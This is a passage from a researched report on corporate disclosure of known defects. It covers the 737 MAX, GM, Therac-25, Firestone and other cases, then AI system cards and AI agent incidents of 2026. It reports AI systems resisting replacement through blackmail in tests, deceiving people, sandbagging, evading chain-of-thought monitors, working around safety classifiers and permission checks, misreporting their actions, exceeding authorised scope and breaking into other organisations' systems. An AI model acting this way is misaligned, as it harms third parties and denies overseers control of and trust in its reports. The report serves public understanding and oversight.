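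The fullest public account of such a case is the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. In 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could activate MCAS.

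In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours the company asked the Federal Aviation Administration for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. Boeing told airlines about MCAS within two weeks, and newspapers reported that pilots had not known it existed. In December an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing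 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

More than half of the victims therefore died before the public had heard of MCAS. As at Yakima, people in charge knew of a danger and chose an interim measure that left the product in use. Earlier disclosure might have saved the passengers on the first flight, because the pilots would have known what was pushing the nose down. The public already knew about MCAS by the second crash, so saving those passengers would have required a regulator willing to ground the aircraft.

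Boeing had no legal duty to share the ten-second test result with the FAA or with airlines. The House committee considered this a strong argument for creating such a duty. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's command. The following month Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the agency.

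### How a known defect stays hidden

GM's staff had classed the stalling as a matter of "customer convenience", in the Valukas report's words, quoted by GM Authority (2014). Committees therefore debated whether each possible repair was worth its cost, an approach that suits minor faults such as a rattling door but not a defect that disables airbags. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the report had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. That can be true only because the employees who weighed the cost did not think safety was involved.

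Critics doubted that GM's misunderstanding was so innocent. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused him of leaving out documents in which senior managers treated stalling as a safety defect. The group also pointed out in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that there had been more than 300 safety recalls for stalling. The objection is serious because an engineer could see the danger of losing power on a motorway without knowing anything about the airbags.

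Operators of the Therac-25 had also come to regard its warnings as a nuisance. The machine stopped often, and one clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator's manual did not explain messages such as "Malfunction 54", and the operator could usually resume treatment by pressing one key. Nearly all the interruptions were harmless, so operators had no reason to treat a dangerous one differently.

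In other cases, the information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. AECL had no procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents, and its American and Canadian customers learned about most of the problems from one another. The people investigating the airbags at GM did not use relevant data in the company's own databases, and the unchanged part number misled them. Insurance Journal reported that one of GM's safety teams tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park.

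The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain's entry in the maintenance log listed the warnings he had seen but not how the crew had regained control, so the next crew flew without that information.

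A duty to report known defects does little when a company holds all the evidence of a defect but no single employee understands it. Companies would also need a duty to investigate complaints and combine the results.

Lawsuits both exposed these defects and helped hide them. The Georgia patient's suit gave AECL formal notice of an overdose in 1985, and an expert working for a Georgia family discovered GM's altered switch. But a company can end a suit by paying, often on condition that the plaintiff keeps quiet, and then the next victim's lawyer has to start again. AECL settled the Georgia patient's case and the second Yakima case out of court. One suit over the Therac-25 accidents was settled before the lawyers could question the programmer who had written the machine's software, and Leveson and Turner could find out nothing about his training. GM settled with the Georgia family in 2013, under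 confidential terms, several months before the recall.

Regulators depended on the manufacturers for much of what they knew. The FAA allows some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, to check on its behalf that designs meet federal rules. The House committee documented four instances in the MAX programme in which these employees did not pass on important information to the FAA. In 2016, one raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not tell the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

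The committee acknowledged that some of the failures to disclose broke no rule. Some delegation is also hard to avoid when the manufacturer employs most of the people who understand a new design. The FDA had a similar problem with the Therac-25, even though it had not delegated its work. It had let the machine onto the market after only a notification that it was equivalent to existing products. In 1987 an FDA official wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail.

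### Firestone tyres and the early-warning law

In the 1990s, the tread began to peel off Firestone tyres at high speed. This often happened on the Ford Explorer, a sport utility vehicle that could then roll over. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration eventually received reports of 271 deaths. Ford blamed the tyres, while Firestone blamed the vehicle and the low tyre pressure that Ford recommended.

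Several groups had evidence of the tyre failures before the public did. Ford began replacing Firestone tyres in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries in 1999. It did not tell NHTSA, because US law did not require it to report a safety campaign abroad. Firestone had a growing number of injury and damage claims, but its executives told Congress that the company had not used claims to judge how its tyres performed. An analyst at the insurer State Farm wrote to NHTSA in 1998 about 21 tyre failures, and the agency did nothing.

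Some lawyers for the victims also kept quiet. Keith Bradsher reported in the *New York Times* in 2001 that they had recognised the problem in 1996, but feared that a government inquiry might find no defect and weaken their clients' cases. A Houston television station, KHOU, broadcast the story in February 2000. NHTSA opened an investigation in May, and Firestone announced a recall in August.

Congress passed the TREAD Act (Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation Act) that autumn. It requires manufacturers to tell NHTSA about safety recalls in other countries. Under its early-warning rules, they must also regularly send the agency data on deaths, injuries, complaints, warranty claims and reports from their own field staff, even if they haven't concluded that a defect exists. This was a sensible response to the Firestone case, where the claims were on file but nobody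 had concluded that there was a defect.

The GM ignition switch was an early test of the law, and the results were poor. The law sent NHTSA reports that would once have stayed in the manufacturer's files, but NHTSA still had to recognise what they meant. By the Center for Auto Safety's count, GM had sent the agency 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled cars by the end of 2013. That figure covers claims of every kind, and any fleet of that size will have many crashes unrelated to its ignition switches. NHTSA staff did notice the airbag failures and proposed an investigation in 2007, but their managers decided that the data did not justify one. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA did not check whether manufacturers' early-warning data were complete and accurate.

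### Are these cases typical?

People remember the Therac-25, the Cobalt and the 737 MAX because their defects killed people. If a hundred manufacturers hid a defect and ninety-five repaired it before anyone was hurt, historians would probably write about the other five. We therefore can't use the famous cases to estimate how often secrecy leads to harm.

One of the quiet repairs later became known. In 1978 William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the new Citicorp Center in New York, calculated that the 59-storey tower was much weaker than he had thought against winds striking its corners. The builders had joined its steel braces with bolts instead of the stronger welds he had specified. He estimated that if a power failure disabled the device that steadied the tower, a storm of the kind New York could expect about once in 16 years might bring it down.

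LeMessurier told Citicorp and city officials, and welders strengthened the joints at night over several months. The authorities prepared an evacuation plan, and in September a hurricane approached the city but veered out to sea. The public heard only that the building was getting extra reinforcement, and most of the city's newspapers were on strike. The full story came out in 1995 in a *New Yorker* article by Joe Morgenstern.

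The tower stood and nobody panicked, but secrecy meant that people who lived and worked nearby didn't know about the risk, and other engineers waited 17 years for a lesson they could have used. The outcome might have been very different if the hurricane had come ashore. Researchers at NIST later found that winds against the corners were probably less dangerous than LeMessurier had believed, and questioned whether the repair had been necessary. If he had published his calculation in 1978, someone might have corrected it then.

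The usual story about the Ford Pinto is partly wrong. In that story, Ford knew that the small car's fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit the car from behind, and decided that paying for the deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair. The evidence cited for this is a Ford memo that set $137 million in costs against $49.5 million in benefits, with each life valued at about $200,000. Mark Dowie made the memo famous in *Mother Jones* in 1977, and estimated that at least 500 people had burned to death.

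Gary Schwartz, a law professor, examined the records in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He found that Ford had written the memo for NHTSA about a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The memo covered all American cars and light trucks, not the Pinto in particular, and did not deal with rear-end collisions. Its value for a life came from NHTSA. The agency had counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires, and the car's overall death rate was about normal for its size.

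Schwartz did not clear Ford completely. The Pinto did somewhat worse than comparable cars in fatal rear-end fires, and Ford's managers had seen crash tests that showed the tank was weak and had turned down inexpensive improvements. Ford still kept a known defect from its customers. But Schwartz disproved the popular story that executives put a price on their customers' deaths in a secret memo, and a disclosure law based on that story would target the wrong conduct. Engineers weigh cost against risk in every design, and a rule that punished them for writing the calculation down would mainly discourage them from keeping records.

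Even a biased selection of cases can show how secrecy did harm in one of them. The hospital in Tyler took its Therac-25 out of service after the first overdose. AECL's staff told the hospital that there had been no others and suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm looked for one and found nothing. The hospital resumed treatment on 7 April 1986, and the second overdose came four days later. If the hospital had known about the injuries in Georgia, Ontario and Washington, it would very probably have left the machine off. That inference holds regardless of how many other companies have kept defects secret without causing harm.

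### Asilomar: a warning before any harm

Scientists gave a much earlier warning about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

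In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. They had no evidence that anyone had been harmed and said the danger was only a possibility. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause.

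About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as scientists gained experience.

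No known outbreak has resulted from the research, but we can't tell from this whether the precautions worked or the danger was never there. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the whole response excessive. The scientists also had an easier decision than a manufacturer does, because they were delaying future experiments rather than withdrawing a product that customers had already bought.

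Other critics thought Asilomar was too narrow. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that the organisers had reduced a political question to a technical one about laboratory safety. They left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, and scientists kept control of the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy in private.

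The letter had nevertheless allowed others to object. When Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier work for several months and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field. The panel heard from scientists on both sides and recommended that the research go ahead with a few safeguards beyond the NIH's.

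## What do AI developers publish about a model's weaknesses before release?

AI developers describe a model's weaknesses mainly in its system card, which normally comes out on the same day as the model. A large AI company now publishes several of these cards a year. The longest run to more than 200 pages and include results that embarrass the company. But the developer largely decides which tests to run and which results to publish, and outsiders can check few of the results.

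### From GPT-2 to the system card

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English, and held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the work OpenAI and its partners did in those nine months, which included measuring how credible readers found the text and building a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time.

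Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model in August, so the delay kept the model from the public for less time than OpenAI had planned.

In early 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a short standard document for any trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* recommends that developers state what a model is for, how they tested it, and how its accuracy differs between groups of people. One example in the paper gives separate error rates by age and gender for a program that detects smiles in photographs. A single overall error rate could hide the fact that such a program often fails on older men.

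OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) focused more on what people could do with a model and what the model itself might do. More than 50 outside experts tried to get harmful answers out of GPT-4, a practice known as red-teaming. OpenAI published some answers from an early version beside those from the released version. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version listed several methods, while the released version refused.

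The best-known passage in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, an outside group. The model tried to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The group never had access to the version that OpenAI released. The card also came out after the public had begun using GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed on the day the card appeared that its Bing chatbot had been running an early version of the model for five weeks.

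### Inside the cards of September 2026

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day it released the model. The card begins with tests for catastrophic risks, which the company runs under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic treats the model as able to help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not a novel one. It reached the second judgement partly because Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below the threshold for novel weapons.

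The same part covers the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic rates this risk as low. It raised the estimate from "very low" three weeks earlier, in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation that Anthropic reports. The company therefore set its classifiers, which block dangerous requests, to leave a wider margin for error, and it admits that they also block some harmless work.

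Most of the poor results are in the next two parts. On single harmful requests, Opus 5.5 gave a harmless response slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly when the subject was illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but surveillance and influence operations worse. As an agent that writes code or operates a computer, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the finished product's extra safeguards, so the results are better evidence of how the model itself behaves than of what a customer could get it to do.

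The alignment part covers misbehaviour that nobody asked for. It relies mainly on an automated audit, in which one AI model plays the user and simulates the surroundings while another scores the tested model's behaviour. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 improved on nearly every measure across about 2,000 scenarios. *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that attempts to cross set limits fell by about 85% compared with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and that the model itself reported the remaining ones, all of low severity. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

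In its system cards, Anthropic also assesses the model's welfare, meaning whether it may have experiences that matter morally. Much of this assessment rests on interviews with the model. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most system cards at length as thezvi, quotes Anthropic's warning that recent Claude models do not fully trust their self-reports. The last part of the card covers capabilities, and much of it would work equally well as advertising.

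OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra opens with a one-page summary of seven points. One is the cyber capability already described, and most of the others are improvements. For instance, in a simulation built on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and the company admits that this safeguard is getting weaker. Astra can control this text better than Sol could and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to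 evade monitoring. Anthropic reported something similar that week about Mythos 5.1, which was among the best models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning. Two competitors found the same weakening with different tests, which makes the finding more credible than if only one had reported it.

eWeek's article on the release, *GPT-6 Astra*, treated the loss of monitorability as one of the model's most controversial features, citing OpenAI's own overview as evidence.

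A card can change after release. OpenAI (2026) keeps a log of changes at the top of the full Astra card. According to the log, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a medical benchmark on 22 September because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. A week later it added an appendix for a new line of always-on agents built on the same model. Customers who read the card on launch day would have to return to it to learn of either change.

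Both companies mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones. "Half as many flags as Sol" and "85% fewer attempts than Opus 5" have no common unit, so a hospital choosing between the two suppliers could not tell from these figures which model oversteps its limits less.

### Short, late and missing cards

For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google published a brief model card and a separate report on the most dangerous capabilities. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasted Google's short overview with the roughly 150-page card Anthropic published the same month, but complained that both companies described tests whose results they withheld. Developers generally justify such omissions by saying that the details could help someone build a weapon. That is a good reason to withhold a laboratory protocol, but a weaker reason to withhold a test score.

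Meta's model card for Llama 4, from April 2025, lists detailed benchmark scores but covers weapons, child safety and cyberattacks in a few paragraphs without scores. Llama 4's users needed safety scores more than users of most models did, because Meta let anyone download the model and so could not withdraw a version that turned out to be dangerous.

The model cards from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are only a few pages long, but they sometimes disclose weaknesses plainly. The November 2025 card for Grok 4.1 shows that the model did worse than Grok 4 on a test of honesty, and that its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 7% to about 20%.

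In 2025 several well-known models went on sale before their cards appeared.

| Model | Released | Card | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | The card came with the wider rollout; only the most expensive subscription had access at first |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | The first release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
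| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | An adviser said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google's explanation was the hardest to accept because the public was already using the experimental model. The first model card was six pages long. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a pledge it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had examined Gemini 2.5.

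OpenAI had a better case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The model was less capable than others the company had already documented, and a month later OpenAI published some of the model's safety results on a web page. If every small model needed a 200-page report, developers would probably write worse reports. But a company that wants to skip the card also decides whether its model counts as frontier and therefore needs one.

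Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4. An xAI adviser replied that the model had been tested, but did not tell customers what the tests had found. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publishing information about a model's weaknesses on the day they released it, and California law had begun to require large developers to do the same for new frontier models.

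Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest measure of openness, which scores companies on 100 points of information about their main models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. In that edition, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

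The fall is partly due to tougher questions and to newly added companies that disclose little. The index also counts facts about training data, computing power and energy use, which have little to do with known weaknesses. A company could publish an excellent account of how its model misbehaves and still score badly, as Anthropic's middling result suggests. The index is therefore better evidence of general secrecy than of hidden flaws.

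### The blackmail test

One of the best-known findings in a system card comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. Testers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and let it read the company's emails. The emails implied that a newer system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an extramarital affair. The testers also asked the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

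Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as having the same values. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had more options, it usually preferred milder methods, such as writing to managers to plead its case.

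Headlines about the blackmail left out that it happened in a test. TechCrunch's was *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*, and the BBC's was *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. Both articles explained the test, but someone who read only the headlines might have thought that Anthropic's engineers were receiving threats.

A month later, Lynch, Wright and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations. The main blackmail test again gave the model information about an affair and a plan to shut it down, this time at five o'clock the same afternoon.

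| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

These rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, and the researchers said they knew of no real case. When they asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it classified the situation as real and 7% of those in which it classified it as a test. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, several of them at AISI, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on scheming models relies too much on anecdotes and too little on control conditions. This criticism weakens the comparison between companies less than it weakens the percentages, because the scenario was equally artificial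 for every model.

Google's model behaved just as badly as Anthropic's, but the May headlines mentioned only Claude. The first company to look for a weakness and publish it got all the bad publicity, while competitors that had not looked avoided it. A company might rationally respond by testing less or describing its results more vaguely.

It is harder to show that the publicity did Anthropic lasting damage. The company reported that its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August. Sales might have grown faster without the story, but any harm was too small to be visible. Some critics regard such findings as advertising, because a model that schemes also sounds powerful. If they are right, developers have an incentive to publish dramatic weaknesses and keep quiet about dull ones, such as a tendency to invent legal citations.

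The unfairness would shrink if every company faced the same tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls OpenAI's system card for a later model "stingy". He wants it to become normal for all the laboratories to run one another's evaluations.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

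On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Internal tests had shown more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

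GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished. The two changes may be connected. Suppose an agent repairing a program finds that it lacks the password to a database. A lazy agent gives up and a well-behaved one asks, but an agent trained never to give up may go looking for the password. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, that the right balance was hard to find.

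This is good evidence that testing before release can change a decision, even when the change is inconvenient for the company, which was about to hold its annual developer conference. Axios reported that OpenAI had earlier slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra itself to add safety tests, after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the critical level.

The public learned much less about GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have from a system card. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the newspaper's report did not identify the evaluations. Without the scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far the model fell short, or whether a competitor's product would have passed.

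Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the decision alongside AISI test results for a different model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. OpenAI had told customers that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

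Both results may be accurate. AISI had turned off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it warned that the model may sometimes have recognised the simulation. OpenAI used different tasks, including its own staff's ordinary coding work. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's overview would have formed too favourable a view of how the model behaves in security work.

OpenAI has also released a model despite a warning. In April 2025, before it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, some of its expert testers said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its measurements looked good and users in a trial liked it. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later published an account admitting that it had no specific test for sycophancy and should have listened to the testers.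 It had not published a system card with the update because it regarded the update as a change to an existing model.

### Who chooses the tests, and who checks them?

Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, is the outside group that appears most often in recent cards. Before Opus 5.5 came out, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and gave it five tasks, mainly to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR worked unpaid and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final version. METR did not assess the model's alignment, so its involvement does not confirm the 85% improvement Anthropic reported.

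OpenAI set different conditions in June, when it gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions and let it read the raw chain of thought, which customers do not see. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). A tester under these terms can still refuse to sign a misleading text, but it can't warn the public about a problem if the company objects. Disclosure deadlines work in software because testers have that power.

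METR has had deeper access at least once. Anthropic gave it the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) published a review that also described how the public version differed. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and the sabotage report on 10 February. METR published its review on 12 March, after customers had been using the model for five weeks.

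Testers also complain that they have too little time before a release. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of some models to days, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work and was confident in its methods.

More time would not solve every problem, because some tests have become too easy. Anthropic's rules for Opus 4.6 required it to consider whether the model could do the work of a junior researcher. The model did so well on the formal tests that they could no longer rule this out, so the company relied on a survey of its employees. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi criticised this step but added that every other company's system was worse. Five months later, models still scored near the maximum on the autonomy tests, and thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic was "going on vibes".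 The surveyed employees know the work better than any outsider, but they also have a stake in the answer, since a finding that the model could do a junior researcher's work would have obliged their employer to add safeguards.

### Use inside the company

A developer's staff use a model before the public does. Anthropic gave its employees access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, and published the system card on 7 April. During those six weeks, no public document described the weaknesses of a model that could find flaws in every major operating system.

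Some of the best evidence in a card also comes from internal use. While monitoring its own staff's sessions, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model started secondary agents with their permission checks switched off. The company says such events made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. At that rate, there could be up to a thousand cases in ten million completions. The company also says the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

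OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees may use them, and it monitors everything the models do inside the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that outside assessors also examine this internal use. They would study a developer's internal incidents, ask whether training might have suppressed the signs of worse misbehaviour, and judge whether its agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing.

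System cards are a poor way to disclose a model's weaknesses before release because developers issue them when a product goes on sale. GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date, and OpenAI is still refining its underlying model.

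## How did the AI incidents of 2026 become known?

A system card covers the weaknesses a developer has found by the time it releases a model. In 2026 the public also learned about weaknesses from what AI agents had done to other people's websites and computers, mostly during tests at the companies that built them. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, people heard about these incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies their agents had broken into. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but none of the cases became public through them.

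### The main cases and their dates

In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. In June, another OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public medical spending. From April onwards, three Anthropic models compromised the systems of three organisations during security exercises.

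Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations in the UK AI Security Institute's test. The visa applications and the false murder tip came from other Anthropic tests. A Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Google confirmed an incident in September after a press report.

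| Incident | Happened | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Government told | Public told | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July, though it already knew of the intrusion | EU authorities, date unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
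| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 agents in the UK test | July | Unknown | Unknown | A government body ran the test | 4 August | AI Security Institute |
| Anthropic model and the visa forms | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model and the murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic and the police, on the same day |
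| Meta model and a company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August | Unknown |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | The press |

Published dates for the Medicare breach and its announcement differ slightly because of time zones. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time, and the prime minister announced it in New York on 23 September, when it was already 24 September in Australia.

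### Hugging Face spoke before OpenAI knew

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose agent it was. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) used a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference to reconstruct the next few days. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI staff found an intrusion in their own research systems, and the next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials they had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI then realised that the attacker was its own agent.

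OpenAI (2026) first told the public about the incident on 21 July. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that OpenAI had not said what data its agents had reached, how long they had had access, or which software they had exploited. A week later, OpenAI named the software, reported that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services, and promised to notify the owners.

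Hugging Face's early announcement had drawbacks too. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how the company extended and corrected its account over two weeks. On 16 July it was still working out whether the intrusion affected its customers. It published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July, later corrected how long the attack had lasted, and on 30 July made clear that the maintainers of the cybersecurity test had played no part in it. Anyone who publishes within days will get some things wrong, and bystanders may have to wait to be cleared. But if Hugging Face had waited, other companies with similar systems would have been warned later.

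### The warnings OpenAI had

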